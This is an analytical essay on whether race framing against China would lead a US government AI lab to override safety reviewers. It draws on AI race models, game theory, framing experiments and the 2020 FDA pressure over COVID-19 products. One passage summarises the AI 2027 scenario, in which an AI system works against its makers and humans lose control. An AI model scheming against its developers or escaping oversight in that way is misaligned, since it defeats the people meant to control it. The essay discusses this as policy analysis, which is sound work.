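# Would race framing push a government AI lab to deploy too early?

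## State AI labs, race framing and safety review: the background

A state AI lab is a project under direct government control that develops frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Its staff may be officials or contractors. As of early December 2026, the United States has no publicly known state AI lab. Private companies build the frontier models and earn money by releasing them.

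Supporters of a state lab see a danger in commercial income. They argue that a government project would have no investors or customers to keep waiting, so it could hold a model back until its safety reviewers were satisfied. Critics answer that a race with China would also create pressure to deploy. The president and cabinet would feel that pressure most, and as the reviewers' superiors, they could overrule them or move the review to someone more willing to approve the model.

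The worry is premature deployment. Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, including use inside the lab or the military that the public never sees. It is premature if it happens before the evidence meets the standard the reviewers had set. Whether the system later causes harm does not affect whether its deployment was premature.

*Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024) bluntly attacks a proposal for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches or beats people at every kind of mental work. Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wrote that in a race nobody will have the chance to solve the technical problems of controlling such a system and giving it the goals its makers intend. But this is an argument against anyone racing to AGI, including companies,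 so it doesn't show that a state lab would be hastier than a company.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the research organisation RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, compare two precedents for a US AGI programme. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, was a classified military effort with a single purpose, while the Apollo moon programme was public and civilian. Each cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year. Chessen and Martell argue that copying the Manhattan Project could spark the militarised race with China that Washington wants to avoid, and that the United States might lose it because China is very good at building power plants and data centres quickly. They would prefer an open programme that also pays for safety research, but openness would not remove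 the rivalry. Apollo was itself a contest with the Soviet Union, and Chessen and Martell present their version as a better route to American dominance in AI.

### Forms a state AI lab could take

The most drastic option is for the government to take over the companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that oligarchs should not hold what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer argues the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In his view, every big change in information technology, most recently AI, prompts someone to demand central control in the name of safety or security.

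Politicians have shown more interest in owning part of the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would levy a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms and put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Ten days earlier, PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump had also expressed interest in public stakes. Public shares alone would not turn a company into a state lab. A fund can own half of a company and still let its managers decide when a model is ready, which is the decision that matters for premature deployment.

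Or the government could hire the companies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) proposed something close to this. The commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress, and all 12 members voted for the report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Two concrete measures followed:

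- The executive branch would get authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies.
- The defence secretary would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that lets the government push its orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

Neither measure concerns safety testing. The recommendation also does not specify how much control the government would have over its contractors or who would decide whether a system is fit for use. A year later, the commission's top recommendation was instead a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

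### What the government runs now

The nearest thing to a state lab is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), puts the Department of Energy in charge of a national computing platform for science. The department is to use federal datasets to train scientific foundation models (large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks) and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work.

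Political officials run the mission. The energy secretary is responsible for carrying it out and may name a senior political appointee to oversee it day to day, while the president's science adviser provides general leadership. The order covers security at some length, including cybersecurity standards, classification rules and user vetting, but it creates no office to judge whether a model is safe to use. The secretary must send the president a yearly report on topics such as the platform's capabilities, research results and industry partnerships, but the required contents do not include safety findings.

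In its first year, Genesis has mostly funded and equipped research. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), an interview with Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counted 297 projects in the first-year cohort. The mission relies on industry for commercial AI. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits to a consortium set up in February 2026, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google are also contributing. These companies still train their own frontier models and decide when to release them. A government that wanted a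 state lab could build on this arrangement, but it would first have to take over those decisions.

The other new body is the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a task force, not a lab, and is meant to coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. The name reflects Trump's attempt to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group's members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of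 staff, so if the White House set up a state lab, there would already be a line of command from the intelligence services to the president. Trump has said that the group's purpose is to keep America in the lead.

### Race framing by US leaders

Race framing means describing a decision as part of a contest with a rival state, so that delay counts as falling behind. The related emergency framing presents a situation as a crisis that justifies suspending ordinary rules, with or without a legal declaration. The Genesis order uses some of both. It opens by placing America "in a race for global technology dominance" and then calls for an effort as urgent as the Manhattan Project. Critics of this comparison include Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

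On 13 September 2026, Trump used race framing against a specific call for delay. The day before, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. When a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, also report that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and suggested that winning would itself help to deal with the risks, which, if true, would mean that a pause for safety makes the country less safe.

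By November Trump's tone had softened. "I don't mind guardrails," he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, but he objected to rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" to China. He claimed that China has no such rules, but regulations in force there since 2023 require a security assessment for many generative AI services open to the public. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) took the interview as a sign of some openness to safeguards, though it was unclear how much. On the view Trump expressed, safety rules are acceptable until they would lose the country its lead, and a leader who thinks that lead is narrow will object to them sooner.

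All of these statements were about an industry that the government doesn't run. They show that the people who would oversee a state lab readily use race framing, and the Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum on military AI does too. But we can't conclude from them that those people would overrule a safety reviewer who had rejected a deployment.

Overriding a safety review could matter even if a state lab never released the model to the public. A model that can run commands on a computer network could do damage while its developers are still testing it, or once staff start using it inside the lab. A review held only before public launch may therefore come too late.

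### How US drug review works

The US response to COVID-19 provides unusually good evidence of what leaders do to reviewers under this kind of pressure, because the reviewers had standards in writing, presidents of both parties wanted products quickly, and much of what happened is on the public record. The reviewers worked for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines and vaccines companies may sell.

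*Written Testimony of Philip R. Krause, M.D* (Krause, 2024) explained the layers of the FDA's review system to a House subcommittee. Krause was deputy director of the FDA's vaccines office for the ten years to 2021, so this is a senior reviewer's account, and his position may have influenced his views on how far superiors ought to defer.

A company's application goes first to a team of reviewers from different disciplines, who examine the data on safety, efficacy and manufacturing. An office, in this case the Office of Vaccines Research and Review, oversees the team. It coordinates the work, keeps standards consistent across products, and often takes questions to an advisory committee of outside experts. When reviewers disagree, the office director decides. Krause could not remember the office ever overruling an entire team.

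The next level of review is the centre director. The Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research handles vaccines, and a sister centre with a similar structure handles most ordinary drugs. A centre director manages budgets, staff and priorities across very different products and usually lacks the specialists' expertise, but can overrule an office on any ground. Krause thought that keeping standards consistent was nearly always the only good reason to do so, and that overruling the office on a technical question would almost certainly damage confidence in the agency. The law does not enforce this norm. Reviewers can appeal, but Krause said that scientists who challenge a senior leader put their careers at great risk, and that those who decide appeals tend to defer to the leader anyway.

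The officials from there up are political. The president nominates the FDA commissioner, and the Senate confirms the nominee. The commissioner answers to the secretary of health and human services, who holds most of the approval powers in law and delegates them to the agency. The president can dismiss either official. Officials higher in the chain therefore have less expertise but more legal authority, and a determined president can influence decisions made well below the top.

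The FDA reviews products that other people have made, and a separate agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, recommends how to use the vaccines the FDA clears. Krause saw that split as a safeguard, because a body that both approved and recommended a vaccine might hesitate to act when problems appeared. In a state AI lab, by contrast, the builders, reviewers and eventual users could all work for the same government, perhaps for the same cabinet secretary.

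### Emergency authorization and licensure

The FDA can let a vaccine onto the market in two ways. Licensure is full approval. An emergency use authorization (EUA) is temporary permission, and it becomes possible only after the health secretary has declared that circumstances justify it. Krause set out the differences:

| | Emergency use authorization | Licensure |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that it works | Reasonable to believe that it "may be effective" | Effectiveness, on a higher level of evidence |
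| Evidence on safety | Known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks | A more substantial safety database |
| Safety follow-up for COVID-19 vaccines | Median of 2 months | At least 6 months |
| Manufacturing | Less information | Fuller information, and production in approved and inspected facilities |

A median of two months means that half of the trial's participants had been followed for at least that long. For COVID-19 vaccines the office also set a numerical bar for efficacy, which is the proportion by which a vaccine cuts the rate of disease:

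efficacy = 1 − (rate of disease among the vaccinated ÷ rate of disease in the comparison group)

The vaccine's measured efficacy in the trial had to be at least 50%, with 95% confidence that the true figure was at least 30%. The second condition ruled out small trials. Suppose 20 people fall ill in the comparison group and 10 in a vaccinated group of the same size. The measured efficacy is 50%, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be below 30%, so the vaccine would fail.

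When there are two standards for release, a product can come out sooner without anyone contradicting a reviewer. A vaccine with good results and two months of follow-up qualifies for an emergency use authorization (EUA) while still months away from a licence, and a political appointee's declaration makes the EUA available. The lower standard remained meaningful in 2020 because the FDA's vaccines office wrote its criteria.

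## How a race changes the decision to release

Leaders can release a system early without contradicting its reviewers by lowering the standard it has to meet. A race also lets them accept everything the reviewers found and still release the system, on the grounds that waiting is more dangerous.

Suppose a state AI lab has a model ready and its safety reviewers ask for time to do one more review. Waiting is worth it if

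(r0 − r1) · H > c + q · V

where:

- r0 is the chance of a serious failure if the lab releases the model now, and r1 is the chance if it waits for the review and acts on the results.
- H is the harm that a serious failure would do.
- c is the ordinary cost of delay, such as the benefits that users miss in the meantime.
- q is the chance that the wait lets the rival get ahead.
- V is the loss if the rival does get ahead.

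Let r0 be 6%, r1 be 2%, H and V both be 100 units, and c be 0.5. The review lowers the risk by four percentage points, which is worth 4 units. If q is 1%, waiting loses 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 units, so the lab should wait. If q is 10% and the model is just as dangerous, waiting loses 10.5 units, so the lab should release. The lab breaks even when q is 3.5%.

Race framing changes the estimates of q and V. Reviewers can estimate r0 and r1, at least roughly, by testing the model. They don't assess how close China is or how much a Chinese lead would matter, and outsiders can't check either figure, because both rest on secret intelligence and guesses about the future. A leader who persuades the cabinet that V is 200 instead of 100 halves the break-even to 1.75% without disputing any test results. Emergency framing can similarly raise the estimate of c, which was high in the pandemic because people were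 dying while the reviewers worked. In this example, once c passes 4, the lab should release even if it has no rival.

Contributors to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, accept that American superiority in AI has some benefits at the margin. But they object that race framing leads people to treat those benefits as goals to be pursued unconditionally, without the cost-benefit analysis that other technologies receive. In the inequality, treating the benefits this way amounts to putting no upper limit on V, so no review is ever worth the wait. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice" and gives the example of Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a 2025 hearing by saying that America would beat China through innovation, not by burdening developers with European-style rules.

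A release can pass this test and still fall short of the reviewers' standard, so a leader could be right to deploy a system prematurely. How likely this is depends on how races work.

### The original race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the Oxford researchers Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race to build the first true AI in which every team is tempted to skimp on safety. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

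Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the terms of the release inequality, e is roughly V divided by H, so the example above had the highest enmity the model covers. The model also draws each team's capability at random from between 0 and μ. Skill mostly decides the race if μ is high, but a team can gain a lot by cutting safety if μ is low.

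Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than letting a rival win. But with n teams it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

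s = μ / (e · n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. More enmity and more teams therefore both mean less safety.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's margin over the next team, Δ, determines how careful the leader can be. Let s now be the leader's safety. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly the probability that its system would succeed. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The two are equal at s = Δ/e. If the leader were any safer than that, the runner-up would do better by overtaking. With full enmity (e = 1) and a margin of 0.3, the leader's safety is only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%.

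There is also an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability and the weaker teams take more risks. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

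The most capable team wins in every case. The teams cut safety to get ahead of one another, but they finish in the same order as they would have if none of them had cut it.

A race is more dangerous when teams know how strong they and their rivals are, because they can then tell when caution would make them lose. A team without this knowledge might be the strongest, in which case it would win anyway and taking risks could only hurt it. A team that knows it is weak doesn't have that reason to be cautious, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to take risks to stay ahead.

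Adding teams usually raises the danger too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

Merging the American companies into a state lab would reduce the number of teams, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend in most situations, but it could also raise the enmity by turning a commercial rivalry into a national one. In the table, going from five teams with e = 0.5 to two teams with e = 1 lowers the danger from 60% to 50% if nobody knows any capabilities, and makes almost no difference if everyone knows them all. These percentages are not forecasts, because the teams in the model choose only once and all dislike each other equally.

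### Later models

The finding about knowledge may not hold in a race that goes on for years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. They can race forever only when the risk is low. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, perhaps because each firm holds back only while it believes the other is doing the same. Secrecy might therefore encourage caution in a single short race but make a lasting slowdown harder to maintain.

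In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. They show that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves money from safety to speed, so their result on the number of rivals matches the original model's. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. "Cautious public entry" is one of the remedies that help in some circumstances, and a state lab would fit that description only if it waited for its reviewers.

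Other models deal with the value of speed. Investment theory usually predicts that people facing great uncertainty will wait, because waiting brings information. The same reasoning supports doing one more review before a release. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up anyway by treating AGI as a preemption game, in which a player gains by moving before its rival. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the value of a head start depends on how uncertain the technology is. If there is no uncertainty, the smallest advantage guarantees victory. An advantage counts for less as uncertainty grows, and the paper's subtitle suggests that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. A few weeks' delay to one release may therefore change q very little.

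### Arguments that racing is self-defeating

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the two main premises of the case for racing but argue that these are reasons not to race. The first premise is that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first.

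If both are true, China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. Hiding such a large project would be very hard. If Chinese spies could steal the results, the United States would gain no lead, and if they couldn't, China would have more reason to attack. China might hold off if it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

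The premises also make losing control of the system more dangerous, because software that could defeat every army would threaten the country that made it. Its abilities would probably have to improve very fast to give a decisive advantage, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. If people did keep control of it, the few in charge would have overwhelming power over their own country, which conflicts with the goal of defending democracy from authoritarianism.

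In the release inequality, this means V can't rise on its own. A leader might argue that the new model is so powerful that falling behind would be ten times worse than people had assumed. Raising V to 1,000 and leaving H at 100 cuts the break-even q from 3.5% to 0.35%. But a failure of such a powerful model would presumably be worse too. If H also rises to 1,000, the break-even q is 3.95%, slightly above the original 3.5%. Race framing that mentions only the rival's gain leaves out this increase in H.

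Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. Each would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to. With these payoffs, holding back is the better bet if the chance that the rival will do the same is above one in nine, so inspections wouldn't have to be perfect. But the threshold is low because 10 is so much larger than 2, and someone who thinks victory is worth more than 2 will want much better inspections.

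Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. They then change two of these payoffs.

The payoff when both sides race is lowered from 2 to 1 because racing adds to several dangers, including nuclear instability, misuse and loss of control. Better technical safety work would not remove all of these, and laws and treaties take time. Racing also leaves less time for the technical work. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Much of that work is finding out when a system is becoming unsafe, which is of little use unless someone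 can then stop its development or release. Safety reviewers are also of little use if their superiors will overrule them.

They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that reaching AGI first would bring world domination. A narrow lead might not be enough, and rivals could steal the model or sabotage the project.

Even with the new numbers, racing never does worse than holding back. Either choice is worth 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose China has an 80% chance of holding back if the United States does, but only a 40% chance if the United States races. Holding back is then worth 2.4 on average, and racing is worth 1.8.

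Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so American restraint could still make a difference. But Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with six American companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

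All of this is about a country's whole strategy, but a leader deciding on one release can tell himself that the race has already begun and that this model won't change what China does. He might be right about each release and still help cause the race.

### If the rival is close and careless

The arguments against racing are weakest when the rival is going to race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, which they consider unrealistic. Katzke and Futerman describe a version in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. In that case, a state that puts its survival first will build superintelligence. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher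 who wants the United States to win the race, calling the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful".

A careless rival strengthens the case for early release, even for someone who feels no hostility towards the rival or its government. Suppose the rival's model would have a 30% chance of serious failure, with H still at 100. Letting the rival get ahead then means an expected loss of at least 30 units, and the break-even q is about 12%. If q is actually 25%, waiting loses 8 units and the review gains only 4. The lab should then release a model that its own reviewers haven't cleared, because the likely alternative is a worse model.

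I find no flaw in that reasoning, but it holds only if releasing early would prevent the rival's model or protect people from it.

 If the rival will release its model anyway, its 30% chance of failure remains, and the early release only adds another 6%.

The reply also depends on the facts about the rival, and race framing can lead people to accept claims about the rival whether or not they are true. Trump's mistaken claim in November that China has no AI rules made China sound more careless than it is. A government with good intelligence on the rival's progress could correct such errors, if its leaders were willing to listen.

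### Evidence that framing changes choices

People in Washington seem confident that race framing works. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But few experiments have tested this, and none of those described here had officials decide on a release that safety reviewers opposed.

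The most relevant experiment appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 survey report. The researchers randomly assigned Americans to read different short news articles, then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. An article that quoted a National Security Council official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead had little effect on their answers. One that quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. A similar warning that quoted Stephen Hawking had little effect, so the result may depend partly on who gave the warning or how it was worded.

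This is weak evidence that race framing fails. Everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, first learned that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment compared some race framing with more of it. Respondents also gave opinions on national policy rather than deciding whether to release a model.

A much smaller test appears in a forum post titled *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*. About half of its 42 participants imagined being the US president and hearing that China had made an AI breakthrough, and then all 42 estimated the chances of various kinds of cooperation. Imagining the scenario may have raised the estimates, but a sample of 42 volunteers from one online community is weak evidence.

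In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play competing companies in a game with money at stake. They analysed 338 participants. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A game lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but every Unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out the winner's earnings. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

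The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. An exploratory analysis found that players reacted to each other. If a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that pattern was less robust. Every pair was in a race, so the experiment didn't test how players would behave without one, or if the task were merely described as a race. The results suggest that news of a rival cutting corners could be more persuasive than a general appeal to win.

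Polls suggest how voters might react, though they don't test framing either. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when an April 2026 survey made voters choose, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. So a president who cited the race to overrule reviewers could not count on public support.

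Races also do not always destroy safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety organisations are using a supposed arms race to justify lower safety thresholds for military AI. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed risk analysis methods for nuclear power during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave society to decide how much of it to accept.

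Exercises come closer to the pressure of a real decision. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, players act as governments and companies. Katzke and Futerman, citing a 2024 study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, report that the runners-up in these games regularly end up in direct military conflict. This shows what players do once they believe they are losing the race, but the game's designers chose the rules and stakes.

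*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes almost exactly the decision at issue here. A committee of company and government representatives receives evidence that the newest AI system may be working against its makers, while China is only months behind. In one version the committee votes to keep using the system and humans eventually lose control, and in the other it votes to slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote both votes, so the scenario illustrates how a committee might override such a warning but isn't evidence that one would.

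## White House pressure on drug reviewers in 2020

During 2020 the Trump White House pressed the FDA to release three COVID-19 products: the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, blood plasma from people who had recovered, and the first vaccines. Much of what outsiders know about the private side of this pressure comes from an August 2022 report by the Democratic majority of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The majority accused the administration of a "crusade against FDA", but they also printed many of the emails and text messages and interviewed Stephen Hahn, Trump's own choice as FDA commissioner. The messages are hard to dispute, though the majority chose which ones to print. Hahn's recollections need more caution because many of his own scientists had doubted that he would stand up to the president, which gave him reason to stress the times when he did.

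### Hydroxychloroquine

Doctors already prescribed hydroxychloroquine for malaria and some other diseases. On 18 March 2020 the health secretary, Alex Azar, told Hahn to look into it and the closely related drug chloroquine, citing a comment Laura Ingraham had made on her Fox News show. The next day Trump stood beside Hahn at a press conference and said that hydroxychloroquine "could be a game changer". On 21 March he demanded its immediate use on Twitter. The Select Subcommittee noted that he relied on a French study of only 36 patients.

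Rick Bright, who ran the federal agency that funds emergency drugs and vaccines, alleged that the White House wanted much wider use of chloroquine than the FDA eventually allowed. He made the allegation after the administration moved him out of that job, so he had a grievance. By his account, the health department's top lawyer told him on 23 March to set up, within two days, a national programme to give people the drug outside hospitals, without close supervision by a doctor. Bright and the head of the FDA's drug centre argued for an emergency use authorization (EUA) limited to hospital patients. The FDA helped to draft the request for this limited EUA, then granted it on 28 March. A week later, Bright alleged, a senior health official ordered supplies for pharmacies too. When a colleague objected that the EUA covered only hospital patients, the official answered that doctors could prescribe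 an approved drug as they saw fit.

BioCentury's *Documents show minimal data supported FDA's authorization of malaria drugs for COVID-19* (2020) described the agency's internal review, which became public through a BuzzFeed News lawsuit. The reviewers listed the drugs' known and suspected risks and stressed the need for controlled trials, but they did not explain how the agency had judged the potential benefits. Nobody had to overrule them in writing, because the FDA treated very little evidence as enough to meet the low standard for an emergency use authorization.

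Prescriptions for hydroxychloroquine rose by nearly 2,000% in March. In mid-April Hahn's deputy, Amy Abernethy, warned him about a study suggesting that chloroquine could be dangerous, and on 24 April the agency told the public about the risk of heart rhythm problems. On 15 June, 11 weeks after authorizing the two drugs, the FDA revoked the EUA, having concluded that they were unlikely to work and that their benefits did not outweigh their risks. Hahn told the Select Subcommittee that the doctors on the White House coronavirus task force agreed.

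Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, had no medical training, but he argued with Hahn repeatedly that the drug worked. Hahn later described some of this pressure as inappropriate. Navarro also had Steven Hatfill, an unpaid medical adviser in his office, draft a request to restore the EUA. Hatfill signed a version on 30 June, then passed the letter to a doctor at the Henry Ford Health System in Detroit, which was studying the drug. He told the doctor never to mention the White House together with Hatfill's name. The hospital group submitted the letter under its own name on 6 July, and the next day Trump praised its research on Twitter. The FDA therefore received a request written by the White House that appeared to come from an independent hospital and had the president's public backing. The agency refused it on about 10 August.

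Hatfill and Navarro kept trying. Hatfill organised a petition, helped senators write a critical letter to Hahn and urged Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, to fire him. Senator Ron Johnson met Meadows in late August and reported that Meadows would ask Azar to issue whatever approval the department could. This was potentially the most serious threat to the reviewers, because the law gives most of the FDA's powers to the health secretary. But Azar did not restore the EUA. Johnson complained that nobody in the administration except Trump, Meadows and Navarro wanted to get involved with the drug.

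Hydroxychloroquine stayed on the market after the refusal. In July, health department officials drafted a document emphasising that doctors could still prescribe it for COVID-19 "off-label", meaning for a use the FDA has not approved. The Select Subcommittee could not establish who had asked for the document.

Later trials supported the decision to revoke the authorisation. *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* combined 13 randomised trials with 18,540 participants. Deaths within 30 days were 8% more common among those who took the drug, with a plausible range from no difference to 16% more. Serious side effects were 24% more common. A review of 11 late-stage trials, *Efficacy of Ivermectin, Chloroquine/Hydroxychloroquine, and Azithromycin in Managing COVID-19*, found that most showed no significant reduction in deaths or severe illness.

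Supporters could reply that they had wanted the drug for prevention and early treatment, not for patients already in hospital. Most of the evidence on deaths also comes from two large trials that used fairly high doses, according to *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*. But under the FDA's rules, supporters had to show that other uses worked.

### Convalescent plasma

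FDA scientists were interested in plasma well before the White House was. Doctors had used it against other infections and considered it fairly safe. Hahn told the Select Subcommittee that the agency had struggled to persuade universities to run randomised trials, so in April it started a programme with the Mayo Clinic to give plasma to patients and record how they did. More than 90,000 people received plasma this way, according to *Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)*, the protocol for a later trial. The programme had no control group, so researchers could only compare patients given plasma rich in antibodies with patients given plasma containing fewer. They reasoned that if the treatment worked, plasma with more antibodies should produce better results.

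By the end of July the FDA was preparing to authorize plasma around the second week of August. Officials including Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, objected that the evidence of a benefit was too weak, and the FDA agreed to collect more. Trump reportedly complained to Collins that his poll numbers were good but "you doctors are killing me". He wanted the authorization by Friday 21 August, before the Republican convention opened the following Monday, and reportedly said it wouldn't matter after that.

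After the deadline passed, Trump used Twitter on Saturday to accuse the FDA of stalling vaccines and treatments until after the election. Hahn phoned him that afternoon to say the agency had reached a decision or was close to one. That evening Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's biologics centre, sent Hahn the results of an analysis of new plasma samples and told him to expect the sign-off in the morning. The FDA issued the emergency use authorisation on Sunday 23 August.

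It is hard to tell how much the president's pressure changed. The FDA had been ready to authorize plasma earlier, on less evidence, and on Friday Marks had told Hahn to expect the new analysis by Sunday. The NIH's objection gave the reviewers perhaps ten more days, and they might have had longer if there had been no convention on Monday.

The description of the evidence clearly became less accurate. Marks had reported a 35% improvement in survival among patients under 80 who were not on a ventilator and had received strong plasma within three days of diagnosis, compared with similar patients who had received weaker plasma. At a White House press conference that Sunday, Hahn said that plasma would have saved 35 out of every 100 people sick with COVID-19.

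Hahn had confused a relative reduction with an absolute one. If 10 in 100 patients die after receiving weak plasma, a 35% relative reduction lowers that to 6.5. Strong plasma would then save 3.5 people in 100, a tenth of the 35 he claimed. The analysis also didn't show how many patients would have died without plasma.

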